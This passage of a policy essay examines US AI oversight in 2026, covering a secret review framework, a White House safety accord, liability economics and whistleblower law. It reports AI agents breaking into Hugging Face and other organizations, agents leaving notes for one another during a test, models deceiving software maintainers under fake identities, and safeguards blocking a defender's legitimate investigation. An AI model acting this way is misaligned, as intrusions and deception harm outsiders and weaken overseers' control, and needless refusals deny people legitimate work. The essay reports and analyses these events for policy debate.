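Not everyone who defends the administration's handling of these launches defends the Fable 5 order. Altman told CNBC, "I thought it was a very productive process," and said everyone would do it better the next time, but he was speaking about GPT-5.6. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, told Politico that the government's concerns were "100 percent legitimate" but that it was likely overreacting. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that rules for powerful models were now right for both the companies and the government, but added, "we should never have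 been here."

The source who explained the GPT-5.6 request to Axios denied that officials had suddenly become heavier-handed, saying the models were so powerful that the government wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Another point in the administration's favor is that few people predicted in 2024 what Mythos would be able to do, so a rule written then might have required the wrong information. By improvising, officials got a government evaluation of GPT-5.6 and a stronger classifier on Fable 5 within weeks. There is no public sign that anyone used Amazon's technique in an attack.

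Altman's praise should be given somewhat less weight. Industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid to press the White House for clarity in case it retaliated, and an adviser to the leading labs said companies were "walking on eggshells". The stronger classifier also fixed what Anthropic described as a minor problem, and it refused more ordinary requests as a result.

The improvised approach served the goal of faster development badly. The Commerce rule would not have delayed any release. Without it, the country's most capable public model was unavailable for 19 days, and its main rival reached most customers about two weeks late. Kahn thinks part of the damage is permanent, because customers in Europe and the United States have learned that they need a fallback, and the most capable open models they could turn to are Chinese. One executive described the result to Politico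 as "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Companies whose leaders had given heavily to elect Trump were now asking for a formal process.

### A rulebook the public can't read

The framework that the June 2026 order called for was ready on schedule, by August 1. On August 4 the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other leading companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it defined neither phrase.

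Two of the reported terms affect how much a review would slow development. Companies should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, so the 30 days would be added to the time they spend on their own testing. During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment where, according to Axios, the company's "employees would be limited from accessing models". If this restricts the company's own researchers, a review would slow the next model as well as the current one. The same term could reduce the danger from models that companies use internally before release, which other rules barely cover.

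Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and their makers disagree about whether that helps them. They would face fewer delays, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Some companies that release weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Semafor noted that firms left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a program whose terms they hadn't seen. The framework would also leave out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, although their developers were unlikely to join any voluntary American framework.

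In a September 9 letter to Trump, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organizations asked him to release the framework. They accepted that security might justify keeping some portions secret, but not the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. The signers ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress to the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, whose foundation had asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the reporting rule in 2024. Adam Thierer of R Street, who had called Biden's order micro-management, told Nolan that Trump's "de facto licensing regime" looked set to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

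People who disagree about reporting agree about this because the two policies have different drawbacks. If the government has no access, officials don't know what a model can do and may fail to prepare for an attack. If it has access under secret rules, officials know what the model can do and gain influence over who can use it and when, but other people can't predict how officials will use that influence or check whether they use it fairly.

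If two developers submit models with similar hacking abilities, officials might clear one after ten days but hold the other for 30, then ask its maker to begin with a short list of customers. They might have found a worse flaw in the second model, or its maker might have annoyed the White House. If the threshold were public, the second developer could point to it and ask for reasons. With a secret threshold, neither the developer nor its customers, its competitors or a member of Congress can show unequal treatment. Giving officials even fuller access to the models would not fix this, and would increase their influence over developers.

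De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls this the difference between a governance process and "a reservation of discretion", and proposes that anyone affected should be able to find out five things. The table compares what they could learn about the framework and about the Commerce rule, which was also partly confidential.

| | Commerce rule, proposed in 2024 | Framework of August 2026 |
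|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, a published number | Decided by the NSA director with a classified test |
| How long the process lasts | 30 days to answer questions, with no hold on release | Up to 30 days, with no public rule on when the clock starts or what happens if officials need longer |
| Who gets early access to a model | Not affected | Partners chosen by officials and the developer, with no published criteria |
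| How to object | Public comments on the proposal, and a lawsuit over a final rule | No published procedure |
| What the public can see | The rule, but not the companies' reports | Neither the rules nor the results |

The Commerce rule shows that officials can publish companies' duties while keeping their secrets. De Mooy gives an older example, the export rules on encryption. For decades, these rules stated a key length in bits above which a product needed attention, so a company could work out its obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She thinks officials could do the same for AI with a public screening test based on computing power or ability. They could also release yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

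One argument for secrecy is that a published threshold for hacking ability would tell foreign governments roughly what American officials consider dangerous, and companies could train a model to fall just below it. De Mooy concedes that firms can get around a computing threshold in similar ways, so she would use any published number only as a first screen. This argument justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not the length of a review or the right to object. Officials have given no public reason for keeping those secret.

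The trend was toward less publication in any case. De Mooy reports that within days of the June order the administration told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to lead evaluation because a standards body can work more openly than an intelligence agency. The Council also wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before officials can take a widely used model offline. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Under that rule, the order against Fable 5 would have lapsed by July 12 unless renewed. The finding would have offered protection earlier, since it would have required the Bureau to write down what it thought the jailbreak allowed before cutting anyone off.

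### The White House accord

By late September the administration had moved toward a lighter approach, after a summer in which agents from several companies had broken into outside systems. On September 29 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of protection:

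- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters he saw "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interpreted the accord as a turn away from the June review system.

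On paper, the accord answers the complaint that companies check their own work. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. The reports go to the company's board, not to the government. Under the accord, a federal official would learn whether a model had escaped a test environment only if the company passed the news on.

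The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, so officials can't use it to make a company hire an auditor.

The federal government may be reconsidering mandatory reporting. On October 4 Trump created a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to report on AI's risks within 120 days. Under its charter, according to media reports cited by Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force would examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past their safeguards. That would cover more than California's law does, since it would include failed jailbreak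 attempts. The task force would also examine the harm that excessive regulation could do, and the charter lists David Sacks among the outside participants.

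## Who bears the risk when oversight is reduced

Under the White House accord, a developer's outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's directors. Directors answer to shareholders, so they will weigh a danger mainly by how much it could hurt the company through lost customers, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The company has a financial reason to prevent harm to anyone else only to the extent that somebody can make it pay for that harm.

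### Why a developer guards against only part of the harm

A court can't collect more than a company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people and firms that can't fully pay what a court finds they owe.

If a developer worth $10 billion releases a model that causes $100 billion of damage, the owners lose their $10 billion and the victims bear the other $90 billion. For the owners, a $100 billion disaster is no worse than a $10 billion one, so they have reason to guard against only a tenth of the harm. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 1% a year, and a safeguard costing $80 million a year would halve it. The safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm a year (0.5% of $100 billion), but the owners won't buy it because it saves them only $50 million a year (0.5% of $10 billion).

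That calculation assumes strict liability. The same firm may behave better under a negligence rule. If courts consider the safeguard part of reasonable care, a firm that buys it owes nothing after an accident, while a firm without it expects to lose 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Buying the safeguard for $80 million is then cheaper. But this works only if victims can show that the safeguard was missing. If they could prove it in one case out of three, the expected loss would fall to about $33 million and the firm would not buy the safeguard.

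Economists have often treated a firm's inability to pay damages and its escape from liability as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for separating them, and the distinction matters for AI because the remedies differ. If victims win only a third of the cases they should, a court could in principle triple the damages, but this has no effect on a firm that is already bankrupt. But inability to pay matters only in very large disasters, whereas missing evidence weakens a firm's incentives to prevent harms of every size.

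OpenAI and Anthropic are worth far more than $10 billion. Much of that value, however, reflects investors' hope of future profits and could disappear after a catastrophe before any court ruled.

A reporting mandate can't increase a developer's ability to pay damages, but it can help prove what the developer knew by creating a dated record. Reports under the Commerce rule would have been confidential, so victims could not have read them, but officials might have learned enough from them to open a case. Without reports, the evidence may exist only in the developer's own files.

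### Who found the Hugging Face attack, and who was told

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a developer's risk falling on somebody else. Hugging Face, which was the first to detect the attack, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had stopped the intrusion earlier that week, had told law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were or which model they ran on. It advised its users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys that let software into their accounts.

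OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21, according to its August technical report as summarized in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). The attack had ended before OpenAI noticed the activity, since Hugging Face's own analysis dates the hacking to July 9–13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

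OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun to contain the damage when the two companies made contact. Both statements can be true, since each company was examining its own systems. Still, Hugging Face knew about the attack days before OpenAI, whose models had carried it out, and for four days after announcing the attack, Hugging Face did not know whom to ask.

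On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It was still notifying the owners. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told Mission Local that the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering the attack, until August 3, to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The law's text on AGORA does not require a developer to warn the company under attack. Members of the public can report incidents to the office, but officials have to review only the reports that developers send.

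The Commerce rule would have done little better. OpenAI's quarterly notice would have been due on July 15, before it noticed the attack. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent its questions on August 1, the answers would have been due on August 31, five days after OpenAI published its technical report. So Trump's revocation of the 2023 order didn't deprive Hugging Face of a warning, because the order never required one.

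Reporting might have mattered more in the spring. According to Nolan, two OpenAI researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents that were struggling with a test began leaving notes for one another. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. If the law had required developers to report unexpected behavior within days, officials could have asked questions two months before the attack, though they might not have seen the danger in a few odd notes.

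A victim suing for negligence would also have to establish what OpenAI knew in May and what it did about it. METR and Redwood Research can't help much, because they studied only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Members of Congress demanded key records "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had to ask publicly for the agents' complete records so that independent researchers could study them (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). He also wanted $100 million of computing power for cyber defense. OpenAI confirmed that it had met him and promised a technical report.

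The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as saying he "strongly" believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. A negligence claim doesn't require malice, but friendly relations with a large partner are one more reason a victim might not sue.

### Organizations whose systems are attacked

According to Avcioglu, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, but hasn't published what this cost. OpenAI reported that none of its own customers' data, products or services were affected, so almost all the direct damage fell outside the company.

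Other organizations were also harmed, though less severely. In July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's service and made unauthorized changes there. Irregular, a contractor, had set up the test incorrectly, giving the model internet access it should not have had (Nolan). Neither Meta nor Irregular named the service, so its customers can't tell whether the changes affected them.

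Safety testing can put outsiders at risk. During evaluations in July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. A law that requires developers to do more testing should also set standards for test environments.

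Much of the financial damage might not count under California law. SB 53 excludes any fall in a company's share value from its $1 billion damage threshold. If an attack cut a listed company's market value by $2 billion and cost $30 million to clean up, only the $30 million would count.

### Businesses and consumers

A business that builds its product on a frontier model depends on safety work it can't inspect. Its customers will complain to it first when the model fails, and it may have to show them that it chose its supplier carefully. It also bears the risk of suddenly losing the model, as Anthropic's customers did when improvised oversight took Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

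Consumers have more influence over a developer than strangers do, because they can stop using its products. But they can only react to dangers they know about, and the Raine case showed that it may take a lawsuit for them to find out. A subscriber who loses $40 to a faulty product also has little reason to sue. If a million subscribers each lose $40, the developer may never pay any of that $40 million unless a court lets them sue together or an official acts for them.

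### People in other countries

The owner of the German website that OpenAI's agents took over in May could not vote in the elections that decide American AI policy. SB 53 would not have helped, because it gives victims no right to sue. The owner would have to bring a separate claim against a company whose records are mostly in the United States. The reporting duties in the EU's code of practice give Europeans some protection. People in countries without such rules depend on the developer to tell them about incidents, and on their own security staff.

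KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying the organizations they affected. This is useful but voluntary, and a small business abroad may not know to ask.

### Smaller developers

Small AI companies both bear risk and impose it on others. They had no part in the summer's incidents, but they may still have to pay to comply with stricter rules that result, or lose customers to larger rivals whose models the government has reviewed. They are also the developers most likely to be judgment proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. A startup worth $50 million that adapts a powerful open-weight model and causes $1 billion of harm can pay for 5% of it.

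SB 53 places few requirements on small AI companies. Its penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and a startup that adapts someone else's model may not count as a frontier developer. That is reasonable while the most dangerous models are expensive to train, but it means the firms least able to compensate victims also face the least oversight.

### Employees who raise concerns

Employees can supply evidence of safety problems because they see it before anyone else does, but they bear the personal risk of reporting it while most of the benefit goes to strangers. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this case and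 a harder one from January 2026, in which a senior OpenAI safety executive lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

American law gives little protection to AI company employees who report dangers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Protections for private workers mostly apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI engineer if they had warned a government agency in June that agents could escape the test environment.

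A chapter of SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's other rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

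If a protected employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections are strong, but they don't cover contractors or engineers who notice a problem outside their own job, who have to rely on older state law that protects reports of legal violations. The list of people an employee may tell doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR.

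#### The three OpenAI dismissals

That omission matters for the dispute that became public in early October 2026, just after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the response.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ). An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company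 strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including its request to keep working with outside evaluators.

The researchers call the reasons given for their dismissals a pretext. Korbak wrote that he was told, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for her work and could not get IT staff to remove it. In their joint letter, the researchers added that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals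 in open letter*).

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its findings. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss individual staff, and a company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, especially secrets that would help someone steal a model. But the three researchers, like a victim of an AI accident, would need evidence that is in the company's files. SB 53's favorable burden of proof might not help them, because neither side has publicly said that the researchers reported anything to the people the law lists.

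Some later events count against the worst interpretation. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI signed up in November. The effect on other employees is harder to observe. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and the dismissals give those colleagues a reason to be afraid, whatever OpenAI intended. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a July letter calling for slower development, but signing with a thousand others is much safer than being the one person who tells an evaluator about a particular test.

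Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face announced its breach without waiting for OpenAI and Reuters found the German case, but it is closer to the truth for incidents that never leave a company's own systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists.

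#### What Congress could change

Senator Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. Unlike SB 53, which sets a threshold of more than 50 victims, the bill would let an employee report a danger to ten people. It would also cover former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

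Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. He and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, have also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

### People who lose when products come late

Outsiders also receive benefits, and the developer is paid for only some of those benefits. Suppose releasing a model three months earlier would give the public $8 billion in benefits, of which the developer would keep $2 billion as profit. Early release would also add one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer worth $10 billion could cover only a tenth of the damage, so its share of the expected harm is $100 million. Early release is better for the public, and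 the developer will choose it because its profit exceeds its share of the expected harm.

If the added chance is ten percentage points instead, the expected harm is $10 billion and the public would be better off waiting. The developer would still release the model, because its $2 billion profit exceeds the $1 billion risk it bears. A developer can also be too cautious. If it expected only $50 million in profit from a model that mostly helped poor patients, it would hold the model back even at the lower risk, although the public would gain far more than it lost.

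People harmed by delay cannot sue over it, and they are different people from those harmed by accidents. A rule can therefore be right on average and still leave a particular patient worse off.

In the Hugging Face case, caution harmed a defender. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The company said this was not an argument against safeguards, and a program that gives vetted defenders fuller access would solve much of the problem. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to such a program.

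These drawbacks weigh most heavily against long reviews and blunt safeguards. A duty to tell a target that its systems are under attack would not delay any product. After the attack, OpenAI tightened its internal systems "at the cost of research velocity", but it did so because of the accident, not because of a reporting rule.

### Insurers and the public purse

Insurance could move some of the risk back to developers, but a flaw in a widely used model is hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their accidents are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set aside a little more than $10 million. If all 1,000 rely on the same model and its failure would cause every loss, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion bill. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but a small insurer could not pay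 $1 billion.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard business liability policies, using wording from Verisk, a company that drafts forms for the industry. A business whose insurer does so bears the risk of its AI tools itself, even if it thought it was insured.

Lawmakers could require developers to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken it when they can't. For the $10 billion developer, a fair premium for full coverage of the $100 billion disaster is $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. If the insurer can check that the safeguard works, the developer saves $500 million by spending $80 million. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the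 same either way and the safeguard saves the developer nothing. The developer would then refuse even a $30 million safeguard, which it would have bought without insurance to protect its own $10 billion.

An insurer can require test records and inspections in its contract, so disclosure to insurers doesn't need a statute. But few if any private insurers would cover $100 billion, and requiring developers to buy very large coverage might keep small ones out of worthwhile work, a drawback Shavell also identified. Victims bear any losses that neither the developer nor an insurer pays, and taxpayers share them if Congress votes for relief. Taxpayers would then be insuring AI developers without collecting premiums or inspecting anything.

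### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

California's suit against OpenAI may recover profits and force changes, but a judgment would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI's proposal for amending SB 53 is aimed more directly at protecting outsiders, because it would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget). Monitoring would help prevent attacks, and a duty to tell the third party promptly would be a small addition that fills the gap that left Hugging Face guessing for four days.

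The Federal Trade Commission can obtain records that victims can't. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

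The commission is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it didn't need a new AI law. It generally can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, and a consumer protection inquiry may do little for a hacked business that was never a customer. But its settlements often last 20 years and can require a company to keep records and submit to outside assessments. If the inquiry ends in such a settlement, two of the largest developers will again have a federal duty to report on their safety practices.
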